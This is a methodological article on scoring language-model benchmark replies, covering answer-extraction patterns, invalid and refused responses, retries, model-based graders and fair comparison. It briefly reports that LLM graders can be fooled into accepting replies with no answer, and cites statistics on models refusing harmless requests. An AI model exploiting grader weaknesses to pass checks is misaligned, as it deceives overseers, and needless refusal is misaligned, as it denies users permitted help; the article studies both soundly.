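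Patterns can be very accurate when evaluators develop them on real replies. In *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) asked models questions about time zones and used patterns to find the time and date in free-form replies. Two people independently marked 3,600 replies as right or wrong. The researchers wrote the patterns using half of these replies, and on the other half the patterns were at least 98% accurate for every model. Checking each model separately matters because a good average can hide poor accuracy on one model.

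### Mathematical answers

A mathematical answer can be correct in many forms. If the reference answer is 1/2, a program that compares characters will reject 0.5. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Memes in LLMs*, first use patterns to find the answer, then put it into a standard form with a program called Math-Verify and parse it with SymPy, which does algebra. Such a program can subtract one expression from the other and check whether the difference simplifies to zero:

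$$(x+1)^2 - (x^2 + 2x + 1) = 0$$

Equivalence checking still requires some judgment. The text "(1, 2)" can mean a point or an interval, and 3.14 is not equal to π, though a teacher might accept it. The evaluator has to decide how much rounding to allow and apply the same limit to every model. Still, a program can be enough to check answers that have a precise form, as Hua and colleagues' results on MATH suggest.

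### Forcing the format

Some software can make a reply follow a fixed structure, such as a record with one field for the answer. At each step, it blocks every token that would break the structure and rescales the rest:

$$P'(t) = \frac{P(t)}{\sum_{s \in \text{allowed}} P(s)}$$

Restricting the model's output to a fixed format guarantees a reply that the harness can read, but not one that reflects what the model would otherwise have said. If the software allows only the four letters as the first token, greedy decoding picks the letter with the highest probability, just as letter scoring does. A model that would otherwise have started with "Sure" or a refusal has to produce a letter. Putting a reasoning field before the answer field avoids some of this problem, whereas putting the answer field first makes the model answer before it reasons.

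Asking a model to answer in a specific format can change its accuracy as well as the answer's readability. Molfese and colleagues describe a trade-off between format instructions, which make answers easier to extract, and free-form text, which can improve reasoning. Holtermann and colleagues found that asking for a short answer containing only the time and date lowered every model's accuracy on the more complex questions. It raised accuracy on simpler questions, except with the Qwen2 models.

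Both studies requested the format in the prompt but did not enforce it, so they don't show whether blocking tokens itself lowers accuracy. An evaluator could test this by running the same items with and without blocking and reading the unconstrained replies by hand. If the unconstrained replies are correct more often, blocking has lowered accuracy. If they are correct equally often but score lower when graded with the patterns, the patterns caused the lower score.

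## How to score invalid and unparseable responses

Even a carefully written pattern fails to extract a single valid answer from some replies. The evaluator can count these replies as wrong, leave them out, give them the credit a guess would earn, or ask the model again. When one model produces many more of these replies than another, this choice can determine which model ranks higher.

### Kinds of invalid response

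Invalid responses have little in common beyond the fact that the harness can't score them. These are invented examples for the photosynthesis question:

| Kind | What the harness receives | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | "Carbon dioxide", when the prompt asked for a letter | The model ignored the instruction, or the pattern is too narrow |
| Several answers | "B, though C is also possible" | The model is undecided, or it went on to discuss another option |
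| No commitment | "Plants exchange several gases with the air." | The model avoided choosing, or the question is ambiguous |
| Truncation | "To work this out, consider what a leaf" | The output budget is too small, or the model is repeating itself |
| Empty reply or service error | Nothing, or an error message | The provider failed, or reasoning used up the budget |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | The developer trained the model to avoid such topics |
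| Deliberate abstention | "I don't know." | The model has low confidence in every option |

A model that replies "carbon dioxide" has given the right answer, however the harness scores it. A service error provides no information about the model. Truncation depends partly on a limit the evaluator chose. A refusal shows which requests the model declines, which may have little to do with whether it could answer them correctly. An abstention can be useful, since someone who would act on a wrong answer may prefer "I don't know".

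The text of an invalid response doesn't always show what caused it. An empty reply can come from a provider error or from a reasoning model that used all its tokens before writing an answer, as probably happened in the study of Igbo culture. Many services return a code showing whether a reply ended on its own or hit the token limit. Evaluators who store that code with the raw reply can tell these cases apart later without rerunning the model.

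### The scoring rules

Suppose a model gives c correct, w wrong and u invalid responses to n items, each with k options. In an invented example with n = 1,000 and k = 4, model A gives 700 correct, 290 wrong and 10 invalid responses, and model B gives 680, 170 and 150.

| Treatment of invalid responses | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | c/n | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Exclude them | c/(c + w) | 70.7% | 80.0% |
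| Give them chance credit | (c + u/k)/n | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Report bounds | c/n to (c + u)/n | 70.0–71.0% | 68.0–83.0% |

Model A leads by 2 points if invalid responses count as wrong. Model B leads by 9 points if they are excluded and by 1.5 points if they receive chance credit. The ranges between the lowest and highest scores that the invalid responses could produce overlap, so they don't show which model ranks higher.

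The formulas differ only in how much credit they give an invalid response. If each one earns a points, the score is

$$\frac{c + a\,u}{n}$$

Counting invalid responses as wrong sets a to 0, chance credit sets it to 1/k, and the upper bound sets it to 1. Exclusion sets it to the model's accuracy on its valid responses, because

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(c + \frac{c}{c+w}\,u\right) = \frac{c}{c+w}$$

Excluding B's invalid responses has the same effect on its score as marking 80% of them correct, which gives B credit for 120 answers that the harness never found.

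If invalid responses earn the same credit for both models, B overtakes A once a exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. A can't get more than 710 items right, so B will certainly lead if at least 31 of its 150 invalid responses contain a correct answer. An evaluator can check this by reading those 150 responses. Reading them can recover answers given in the wrong format, but refusals and empty replies contain no answer.

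Exclusion also scores the two models on different questions. Truncation makes this worse, because hard questions tend to need longer replies. If B would have answered only 30% of its 150 missing items correctly, its score on the full test would be 72.5%, still above A's but far below 80%. Comparing the models only on items that both answered validly gives them the same questions, but still leaves out the hard ones.

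### Exclusion in practice

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) exclude invalid responses but publish the share of valid ones, so readers can recalculate the scores. They asked 32 models whether a character in a story deserves "high", "medium", "low" or "no" responsibility or blame, and compared the models' answers with those of two psychology experts.

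Across all the models and prompts, 98.49% of responses were valid, which makes the scoring rule look unimportant. But the rate fell to 81.61% for one small model, InternLM2.5-1.8B, when the prompt asked it to reconsider its first answer about blame. Most models gave valid responses every time when the prompt asked for the answer alone. Multiplying accuracy by the valid rate gives the score with invalid responses counted as wrong:

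| Model and prompt, responsibility questions | Valid responses | Accuracy, invalid excluded | Accuracy, invalid counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-3.7-flash, step by step | 97.87% | 58.47% | 57.22% |
| Grok-4.3, step by step | 100% | 57.75% | 57.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, step by step | 87.83% | 39.90% | 35.04% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer only | 100% | 36.07% | 36.07% |

Step-3.7-flash leads Grok-4.3 if the evaluator excludes invalid responses and trails it otherwise, though both gaps are small enough to be noise. For Llama, asking for step-by-step reasoning appears to raise accuracy by almost 4 points if invalid responses are excluded, lower it by 1 point if they count as wrong, and raise it by 2 points if they receive chance credit. The bounds for the step-by-step prompt run from 35.0% to 47.2%, so these figures don't show whether reasoning improved the model's judgment.

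Exclusion discards even more data when a score depends on several answers. Yu and colleagues also measured whether models ranked the characters in a story as the experts did, and dropped any story with an invalid response. One of their stories has three characters, a general, a platoon leader and a soldier. If 87.83% of responses are valid and failures are independent, all three responses are valid for only about 68% (0.8783³) of such stories.

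### Guessing on the model's behalf

MMLU-Pro's program picks an option at random when its patterns find no answer, and Nowak and colleagues describe this fallback as standard for multiple-choice benchmarks. On average, it gives the same score as chance credit. One argument for it is that a model that always names a letter gets 1/k of the items right by luck, so a model that sometimes names none would otherwise be at a disadvantage.

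Drawing the guesses at random adds noise that serves no purpose. The standard deviation of the number of lucky guesses is

$$\sqrt{u \cdot \frac{1}{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)}$$

For model B, this is 5.3 items, or about half a point. Rescoring the same stored replies would change the score unless the program used a fixed random seed. An evaluator who wants to give chance credit can add u/k to the number of correct answers.

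Chance credit also rewards a model for producing nothing. A run that failed completely and returned a thousand empty replies would score about 25% on four-option questions, or 50% on yes-or-no questions, and could be mistaken for a weak model. Yi-34B-Chat's 15% on GPQA-Diamond was noticeably wrong because it was below chance. A random fallback would have raised that score and made the formatting problem easier to miss.

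Nowak and colleagues replaced the random guess in their method. When their patterns find no answer, the program takes the last sentence of the reply and chooses the option closest to it in meaning. They argue that this is better than guessing because some of the model's reasoning may point to its answer. But one option is always the closest, so the method can also turn a refusal or an unfinished sentence into a choice. Requiring a minimum similarity would let the program report that it found no answer.

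### Retrying

Evaluators can also handle an invalid response by resending the request. This is reasonable after a service error, because the error prevented the model from answering. For other failures, a retry changes what the score measures. It may also not help, since greedy decoding on deterministic software will return the same invalid reply.

With sampling, suppose that each attempt at item i is valid with probability vᵢ, and both valid and correct with probability cᵢ. Over many runs, the methods estimate three different quantities:

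$$\text{count as wrong: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i \qquad \text{exclude: } \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i v_i} \qquad \text{retry until valid: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{c_i}{v_i}$$

In a hypothetical test, half the items are easy and half are hard. The model's responses to the easy items are all valid, and 90% are correct. On the hard items, only half its responses are valid, and 40% of the valid ones are correct. The score is 55% if invalid responses count as wrong, 73% if the evaluator excludes them, and 65% if the harness retries until it gets a valid response. Unlike exclusion, retrying keeps every hard item in the test. But someone who plans to call the model once per question should expect 55%.

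Desai and colleagues combined several policies in their study of 56 benchmarks. Some replies seemed to be leading to an answer but broke off before giving one, such as a reply to a multiple-choice question that began "As an AI system". The researchers collected new responses to unscorable items until fewer than 10% of a model's responses on that benchmark were unscorable, and dropped the model's score on the benchmark if more than 75% remained unscorable.

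Retrying only when a model's share of unscorable responses exceeds a threshold can treat similar models differently. For example, a model with 9% unscorable responses might get no second attempt, while one with 11% does. If the remaining failures count as wrong and new attempts are right 70% of the time, the second model could gain up to 7.7 points from its retries. Giving every model the same number of retries avoids the problem.

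Readers also need to know how many retries took place. Batzoglou (2026) acknowledges that the final data for *ReplaySCM*, a test of whether models can infer rules from experiments, contain no uniform record of retries for each item. Without one, nobody can work out how often a model succeeded on its first attempt.

### Should an invalid response count as wrong?

Many evaluators count an invalid response as wrong, as De Leon and colleagues did for their heritage benchmark. One reason is that an invalid response may be unusable in practice. If a company's software expects the letter of a multiple-choice option, the reply "carbon dioxide" will break it, just as a wrong letter might cause an error. But a person reading that reply would have the right answer, and many benchmarks are meant to measure knowledge or reasoning. If a model loses points for writing an option's text instead of its letter,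 its score is a biased measure of those abilities.

This bias can be large enough to make a benchmark useless for comparing models. Desai and colleagues excluded four of their 56 benchmarks because the rankings appeared to reflect how well models followed a format. They compared their zero-shot results with those of Stanford's HELM project, whose prompts include solved examples that show models what an answer should look like. The rank correlation with HELM averaged 0.25 on the four excluded benchmarks and 0.74 on the other ten that the projects shared.

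Only three models appeared in both projects, so these correlations are crude. The replies are better evidence. On Dyck, a test of closing brackets in the right order, Llama-2-70B gave no scorable replies. Counting them all as wrong would give it 0%, which would barely reflect its ability to match brackets.

The instruction is sometimes at fault when a model loses a point, so evaluators can't always justify the penalty by arguing that the model ignored a clear instruction. In bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles and another of the excluded benchmarks, the prompt specified a single-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 items had two-step routes as reference answers, such as "west north". A model that followed the prompt and replied "West" got no credit, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52 items. Several of the excluded benchmarks also limited responses to 25 tokens, following HELM.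 That was enough for models that had seen short solved examples, but too little for a zero-shot model that began with an explanation.

Compliance can also depend heavily on the system prompt. Desai and colleagues had Phi-3.5-mini classify online comments as toxic or not, with and without a system prompt that told it to respond only with "True" or "False". If unreadable replies counted as wrong, the model would score close to zero without the system prompt, while a program that always printed "False" would score 89.2%, because that share of the comments was not toxic. With the system prompt, adding two or four solved examples hardly changed the model's accuracy.

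Without the system prompt, the examples made more replies parseable, but they also changed the model's judgments. Half the examples had the answer "True" and half "False", and as more were added, the model's answers moved towards an even split. A higher valid rate therefore doesn't guarantee a better measurement. The experiment covered one model and one benchmark, but it influenced the prompts for the whole study. The study used zero-shot prompts with a system prompt specifying the format wherever answers were short.

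Ismithdeen and colleagues likewise credit clear instructions for their highly accurate answer extraction, since even their prompts that allowed reasoning asked for an answer letter. When nearly every other model can follow an instruction, it is more reasonable to blame the remaining failures on the model.

The strongest reason to count invalid responses as wrong is that excluding them rewards a model for failing to answer hard questions. A model that answers one easy question correctly and leaves 999 blank would score 100%. This is a good reason not to use exclusion alone, but it isn't enough to justify giving invalid responses no credit, because reporting bounds on the score also removes that reward. Counting invalid responses as wrong also encourages guessing, since a model that guesses will score higher on average than one that admits it doesn't know.

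Counting invalid and unparseable responses as wrong is a sensible default once the evaluator has tested the instruction, allowed enough tokens and rerun requests that failed from service errors. The score then measures how often the model gives a correct answer in a usable form. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about the model's knowledge should first try to recover answers from the badly formatted responses, by reading them or using a second language model.

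### Refusals and abstentions

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions that Desai and colleagues gave it. They scored refusals as incorrect on every benchmark with objectively correct answers, so the model couldn't score above 33.4% on WMDP, no matter how much it knew. Guessing on every question would score about 25%.

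That low score helps show what an ordinary user could get from the model, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how dangerous the model might be if another prompt got past its refusals. Excluding the refusals would not solve this, because the 334 questions the model answered may differ from the rest. Retrying until the model answers would measure how long it keeps refusing as well as its knowledge. The clearest report gives the refusal rate, the accuracy on answered questions and the bounds.

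Some safety benchmarks measure refusals, so a refusal there is a valid response. It counts as a success when the request is dangerous and as a failure when the request only sounds dangerous. Across the 53 models, those that refused more of the dangerous requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with an average rank correlation of −0.42 between scores on the two kinds of benchmark. A refusal on a knowledge test may therefore partly reflect general caution that has little to do with the question.

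Deliberate abstention calls for a different rule, because an evaluator may want to encourage it. Some school exams subtract points for wrong answers and give nothing for blanks:

$$\frac{c - \lambda w}{n}$$

A model that is right with probability p gains from answering, on average, only if p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With four options and a penalty of 1/3, a blind guess gains nothing on average, and models rank as they would with chance credit. With a penalty of 1, the model must be more than 50% likely to be right to gain from answering. If all the invalid responses in the invented example were abstentions, A would score 41% and B 51% under that penalty. The prompt has to state the penalty and permit abstention, or the models will lack information about how their responses are scored.

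When a prompt asks for a probability, a model can express uncertainty in a valid response. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models the results of published experiments and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. They scored each forecast p with the Brier score, (p − θ)², where θ is 1 if direct evidence supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

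An evaluator could give invalid responses a Brier score of 0.25, as if the model had said 50%, or 1, the worst possible score. If 5% of responses were invalid, this choice would change the average score by almost 0.04. In the study by Igoe and colleagues, neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6-Sol did significantly better than a constant forecast of 50%, so a model at that level may lose nothing by leaving questions blank if blanks score 0.25.

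### Reporting coverage

Reporting the percentage of valid responses can rule out formatting as the explanation for a low score. In *ReplaySCM*, models read data from simulated experiments on variables that are either on or off, then write rules that could have produced the data. The harness runs the rules and checks their predictions. In the version that hides the order in which variables affect one another, 98.4% of a Kimi K2 model's submissions were valid, but only 0.8% of its answers reproduced all the data it had seen.

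The valid rate is most useful when readers also know which scores include invalid responses. Batzoglou tested two conventional search programs for comparison, and only one of them often failed to produce valid rules:

| | Symbolic search | Structure-learning program |
|---|---|---|
| Valid submissions | 90.0% | 99.6% |
| New experiments predicted exactly, as reported | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| The same, with invalid submissions counted as failures | 80.3% | 89.2% |

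The last row is the product of the first two. The reported figures must be averages over valid submissions only, because every valid submission fitted all the original data, and each program's reported figure equals its separate figure for submissions that did so. A stricter measure in the same table requires every prediction for a problem to be right, and it counts invalid submissions as failures. A reader who assumed that both measures used the same rule for invalid submissions would think the two programs predicted new experiments equally well, even though one produced no usable rules for a tenth of the problems.

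Publishing the counts avoids this confusion, because readers can then apply whichever rule suits their purpose. Dividing the invalid responses by cause also helps. If most of model B's 150 were truncated, the evaluator should raise the output budget for every model and rerun the test. If most were service errors, the evaluator should resend those requests before publishing any score. If most were refusals, neither step would help, and a buyer would need to know which subjects the model refused to discuss.

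## Using a separate language model to extract answers

A reply may be clear to a reader even if a pattern fails to match it. "It's the gas that makes drinks fizzy" is a correct answer to the photosynthesis question, although it contains neither the letter B nor the words "carbon dioxide". Evaluators therefore often pass such replies to a second language model, which can interpret almost any wording. But the second model also makes mistakes, and it may make more of them on one tested model's replies than on another's.

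### Extractors and graders

An extractor receives the question and the reply, and returns the answer it finds in the reply. It doesn't receive the reference answer, so an ordinary program has to compare the extracted answer with the reference afterwards. A grader receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, and judges the reply right or wrong.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write the marking of a reply as two nested functions. If q is the question, r the reply and a* the reference answer, the mark is

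$$E(q, r, a^*) = \psi\big(\varepsilon(q, r),\, a^*\big)$$

Here ε finds the final answer in the reply, and ψ is 1 if that answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. An extractor computes only ε, while a grader computes ε and ψ together, so an evaluator who disagrees with the grader's score can't tell whether it extracted the wrong answer or compared the answer with the reference incorrectly.

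Extractors and graders can treat an ambiguous reply differently. If a model replies "B or C", an extractor, which isn't given the reference answer, can only choose one letter or report that there is no single answer. A grader is given the reference answer, B, and may accept the reply because it contains B. Graders are more useful when answers have no fixed form. If the reference is "the first Moon landing" and the reply is "Apollo 11", a program that compares text will reject a match that most people would accept.

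Developers of image benchmarks adopted the practice early because many of the first models that took images answered in free text, regardless of the format the prompt requested. MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark from 2023, used ChatGPT to map a reply to one of the options when simple matching failed. MathVista, a 2023 benchmark of math problems with figures, used GPT-4 to extract a short answer from each reply, and a program then compared that answer with the reference.

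### xFinder and xVerify

Running a large general-purpose model on every reply is expensive, so researchers have trained small models to extract answers. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained extractors with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each receives the question, the reply, the type of answer to expect and the permitted answers, and it can return "No valid answer". When a reply mentions several possible answers, the training examples label it with the answer that follows the reasoning, or as having no valid answer if it contains no reasoning.

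On tasks that were not in the training data, the smallest xFinder model extracted the correct answer from 93.4% of replies, as judged by human annotators. The best set of patterns extracted 74.4% correctly on the two question types it covered, and GPT-4 extracted 69.6% correctly. Unlike GPT-4, xFinder had learned the annotators' rules in training, so some of GPT-4's errors may come from following different conventions.

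An extraction error doesn't always lead to a marking error. If a model's answer is wrong and the extractor reads it as a different wrong answer, the mark is still correct. This is why the patterns that extracted 74.4% of answers correctly gave the correct mark to 88.7% of replies. The smallest xFinder model gave the correct mark to 97.5%.

Faulty patterns can still severely distort scores. Yu and colleagues took the patterns from three public evaluation frameworks and applied them to zero-shot replies from Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, keeping the other settings the same. The model scored 80.3% with one framework's patterns, 77.0% with another's and 2.2% with the third's. With xFinder it scored 80.2%. In a similar test of ten models on the everyday reasoning questions in CommonsenseQA, a small InternLM model ranked first with one framework's patterns and fifth with another's.

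*xVerify*, which shares several authors with *xFinder*, trains graders instead. Reasoning models write long replies with many intermediate results and revisions, so Chen and colleagues wanted a tool that could read the whole reply and judge whether its conclusion matched the reference. On benchmarks that were not in the training data, the six versions in their main comparison each graded between 95.5% and 96.7% of replies correctly, compared with 96.2% for GPT-4o. Asking GPT-4o to reason before grading slightly lowered its accuracy on these benchmarks and raised the cost on the study's other test set from $13.09 to $20.15.

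None of the six pattern-based frameworks in the same comparison reached 80% overall, partly because Chen and colleagues included question types that some of them don't cover. Math-Verify, the program for mathematical answers, correctly marked 87.7% of the unfamiliar mathematics replies but only 24.6% of those to classification questions. Its overall figure is therefore of little use to an evaluator with a purely mathematical benchmark.

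### Two pipelines

Patterns cost almost nothing to run and handle tidy replies well, so evaluators often combine them with a second model. Ismithdeen and colleagues, in their study of 61 prompts for questions about images and videos, used a pipeline with three steps:

1. A pattern looks for a letter that matches one of the options.
2. If the pattern finds none, GPT-4o mini infers the most likely intended answer from the reply.
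3. If GPT-4o mini can't identify one either, the reply counts as wrong.

The evaluation treated GPT-4o differently from the other nine models. GPT-4o mini extracted the answers, using one prompt for GPT-4o's replies and another for the other models' replies. When GPT-4o refused to answer on safety grounds, the reply was left out of its accuracy instead of being counted as wrong. The dollar sign was also removed from GPT-4o's task prompts, because it refused more often when a prompt used "$LETTER" as a placeholder for the answer. Each change may have been sensible, but comparing GPT-4o with the other models means comparing scores from two slightly different procedures.

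Their hand checks covered one model under each extraction prompt, and the extracted answers agreed with a human reading 99.7% of the time for InternVL2.5-38B and 99.3% for GPT-4o. These figures are reassuring for two strong models, but the checks didn't include the much smaller InternVL2.5-1B, which under some prompts replied with the placeholder "$LETTER" or the word "Incorrect". Asking the extraction model for the most likely intended answer is riskier with replies like those.

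Wang and colleagues needed to mark replies from APIs and chatbot websites in the same way. They first used a program to reduce the website replies to plain text, since formatting and citations might have made the answers harder to find. For multiple-choice and numerical questions, they extracted the answers using pattern matching and GPT-4o mini. For AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test with free-form answers, they used GPT-4o mini to grade the replies.

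The pipeline extracted an answer from 99.9% of replies. That figure includes any answers it misread, so human readers also checked its output. For each combination of system, benchmark and route, they took the lowest-scoring run and read every reply that the pipeline had marked wrong or failed to read. On AA-Omniscience they read a random sample of 100 items. The readers and the pipeline agreed on 98.7% of 1,280 items.

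This audit is good evidence that missed answers did not create the gap between APIs and websites. The websites scored about 85% on average, so about 15% of their replies were marked wrong. Missed answers could explain the whole 3.4-point gap only if more than a fifth of those replies were actually right, and the readers would have noticed that. The readers couldn't have noticed wrong answers that the pipeline marked right, because outside AA-Omniscience they didn't read the replies marked right. On most of the other benchmarks, though, the systems made so few mistakes that such errors could have changed the scores only slightly.

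### How marking errors create false gaps

Two error rates determine how far a score is from the truth. Let a be a model's true accuracy, s the share of its right answers that the marking procedure credits, and f the share of its wrong answers that the procedure credits by mistake. The observed score is

$$S = a\,s + (1-a)\,f$$

Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time, and f is 1% for both. The extractor credits 99% of the first model's right answers but only 93% of the second's, perhaps because the second formats its replies unusually. Their scores are

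$$0.80 \times 0.99 + 0.20 \times 0.01 = 0.794$$

$$0.80 \times 0.93 + 0.20 \times 0.01 = 0.746$$

The first model appears to lead by 4.8 points, although the two models are equally accurate. This gap is a bias, so more questions and repeated runs would not remove it.

Let s be the share of right answers that the extractor credits, and f the share of wrong answers that it credits. If s and f are the same for both models, the observed gap in accuracy is the true gap multiplied by s − f. With s at 93% and f at 1%, a true lead of 10 points appears as 9.2. The extractor therefore understates differences between models but preserves their ranking, as long as s is greater than f. For ranking models, an extractor that is equally mediocre on all of them can be better than one that is excellent on most and poor on a few.

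The overall accuracy of an extractor or grader doesn't show how often it misses right answers or how often it credits wrong ones. Suppose a tool marks 95% of a model's replies correctly, and the model's true accuracy is 80%. The model scores 75% if all the errors are missed right answers, 85% if they are all credited wrong ones, and 80% if the two kinds of error balance.

### EuroLLM's comparison with human readers

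*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European multilingual model, compares pattern matching and language-model graders with human judgment separately for each tested model. The model's developers collected replies from three models to 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, and a human annotator decided whether each of the 1,200 replies matched the reference. The developers prompted the models to finish with "the answer is X" and took the patterns from another team's evaluation. They used three large open-weight models as graders and averaged their marks.

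The published correlations between the patterns and the human marks imply that the patterns never credited a wrong answer. That makes f zero, so dividing the patterns' score by the human score gives s, which appears in the last column:

| Benchmark | Model | Human | Graders | Patterns | Right answers the patterns credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 89% | 88.7% | 84% | 94% |
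| MMLU | Qwen-3-32B | 85% | 84.0% | 79% | 93% |
| MMLU | Gemma-3-27B | 80% | 80.0% | 80% | 100% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.3-70B | 66% | 66.3% | 56% | 85% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3-32B | 73% | 73.7% | 59% | 81% |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-3-27B | 59% | 61.0% | 59% | 100% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.3-70B | 92% | 92.3% | 57% | 62% |
| GSM8K | Qwen-3-32B | 90% | 90.0% | 59% | 66% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-3-27B | 93% | 93.0% | 82% | 88% |
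| GPQA-Diamond | Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 49.3% | 42% | 84% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen-3-32B | 62% | 64.0% | 54% | 87% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemma-3-27B | 46% | 46.3% | 46% | 100% |

The patterns favoured Gemma on every benchmark. They put it ahead of Qwen on MMLU and ahead of Llama on GPQA-Diamond, although the human marks put it 5 points behind Qwen and 4 points behind Llama. On MMLU-Pro, they lifted Gemma from a clear last place to a tie for first. On GSM8K, the three models were within 3 points of one another by the human marks, but the patterns gave Gemma a lead of more than 20.

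*EuroLLM-22B* attributes the errors to formatting. Models put their answers in bold, italics or boxes, which the patterns didn't recognise, and Gemma followed the requested format more closely. Patterns that ignored such marks would probably have done much better, as Holtermann and colleagues' patterns did after they were developed on real replies. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against borrowed patterns than against patterns in general. The EuroLLM team argues that designing the best patterns for each model would be tedious, and that using a grader avoids this work.

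The graders' scores were within 2 points of the human score in all 12 cases, which is consistent with the steadier scores that Hua and colleagues got from a language-model judge. The graders may still be too imprecise to settle a 1-point difference between models. On MMLU-Pro, for example, they narrowed Llama's lead over Gemma from 7 points to 5.

### Correcting a score

An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

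$$a = \frac{S - f}{s - f}$$

For the second model in the invented example, this gives (0.746 − 0.01)/(0.93 − 0.01), or 80%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Estimating s and f takes a random sample of the model's replies and a person who marks them without looking at the extractor's output. The replies that the person marks right give s, and the ones the person marks wrong give f. If the sample contains n₁ right and n₀ wrong replies, the uncertainty it adds to the corrected score is roughly

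$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{a^2\,s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-a)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

For the second model, a sample of 100 replies would contain about 80 right and 20 wrong ones. The corrected score would have a margin of about ±5 points at the 95% level, which is as large as the false gap the evaluator wants to remove. With 1,000 labelled replies, the margin falls to about ±1.6 points. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to expose a serious problem with an extractor but too small to correct precisely for a moderate one.

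Reading the replies that the extractor marked wrong is usually a better use of the time. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, the second model would have 254 such replies, of which 56 would be right. Correcting those marks raises its score from 74.6% to 80.2%, and the remaining error comes from two wrong answers that the extractor marked right. A random sample of the replies marked right can then show whether such errors are common. If a sample of 100 contains none, their true share is probably below 3%.

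Each model needs its own audit, since scoring with the patterns marked 88% of Gemma's right answers on GSM8K as correct, but 62% of Llama's. The prompt matters too. In the xFinder study, the patterns from EleutherAI's harness correctly extracted 81% of answers from one set of replies and 68% from another. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts that no longer required a standard final sentence, although the tasks also changed.

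### Answering the question and guessing

A strong extractor may be able to answer the question itself. Given the unfinished reply "To work this out, consider what a leaf", it should report that there is no answer, but it may return B because B is correct. It may also correct a model's mistake. If the model's reasoning concludes that the answer is carbon dioxide but the reply ends with "so the answer is C", the extractor may return the letter for carbon dioxide instead of C.

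When the extractor answers a question itself, the tested model gets credit for the extractor's knowledge, and the model with the largest number of unreadable replies gains the most. In the earlier example of scoring rules, model B's score would rise from 68% to 80% if an extractor answered the 150 unresolved questions itself and got 80% of them right.

An extractor that sees the question can work out the answer itself, even when the reference answer is hidden. Leaving out the question helps in many multiple-choice tests, since the extractor can often match a reply such as "carbon dioxide" to option B from the options alone. An evaluator can also test the extractor by giving it empty replies or replies to unrelated questions. Any answer it returns is an error, and if those answers are right more often than chance, the extractor is probably solving the questions.

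An extractor can also guess without knowing the answer, particularly if its instructions require it to return a letter. xFinder avoids this by including "No valid answer" among the possible outputs. The instructions should also cover replies with two conflicting answers, as xFinder's rule does, so that the extractor handles them the same way for every model. The evaluator still has to decide how to score unresolved replies.

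### Irrelevant text and related models

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that language models acting as graders can accept replies that contain no answer, sometimes just a punctuation mark or a phrase announcing some reasoning. Extractors largely avoid this weakness. An extractor might respond to such a reply with a guess, but it doesn't see the reference answer, so the reply would be marked correct only if the guess was right. Evaluators who need a grader can test it by including some empty and meaningless replies and counting how many it accepts.

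A grader may also favour models from its own family. Chen and colleagues mention this concern about language-model judges, and they trained versions of xVerify from five model families. Similar overall accuracy across those versions doesn't rule out favouritism, because a grader could be lenient with models from its own family and strict with others.

The EuroLLM figures allow a small direct check for favouritism towards related models. One of the three graders was a larger Qwen model, and another was an NVIDIA model derived from Llama. Compared with the human marks, the graders overstated Qwen's score by an average of 0.4 points and understated Llama's by 0.1. They overstated the score of Gemma, which had no related model among the graders, by 0.6. These differences are tiny and don't suggest favouritism. A grader also has less scope for favouritism when it only has to match an answer to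 a reference than when it judges which of two essays is better.

Promptception is harder to assess on this point because it used GPT-4o mini, with a separate prompt, to extract answers from the replies of GPT-4o, a larger model in the same family. On the benchmark where Ismithdeen and colleagues checked the extracted answers, they matched a human reader's 99.3% of the time, so a large bias is unlikely there.

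### New versions and stored replies

A score also depends on which version of the extractor produced it. If a provider updates or retires the model behind an API, the same replies may get different scores later. A leaderboard that adds models over time could then score older and newer entries with different extractors. Small open-weight tools such as xFinder and xVerify have an advantage because evaluators can keep a copy and continue using it. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical output from an extractor, just as it doesn't from a tested model.

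Storing the raw replies solves most of this problem, because the evaluator can rescore every model with the new extractor, as *SEPAL* did with its corrected rule. Storing the extracted answers as well lets the evaluator see which marks changed.

Stored replies matter most to researchers who study individual questions, because a single marking error can mislead them. Peng and colleagues, for example, look for surprising items, including easy questions that strong models get wrong. In one MATH-500 case, Kimi K2 failed a problem that the generally weaker GPT-4.1-nano solved. A marking error on a strong model's reply would produce the same pattern, and reading the reply is the simplest way to rule that out.

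## What makes a comparison between models fair

Even if evaluators could mark every reply perfectly, the result of a comparison would still depend on the prompts. Part of a prompt's effect varies from model to model, so evaluators have to decide which prompt each model should get. They use four main standards of fairness to decide, and the same results can produce different winners depending on the standard.

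### Four standards and one example

Let s(m, p) be the accuracy of model m with set-up p, which includes the prompt template and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort.

| Standard | Model m's score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
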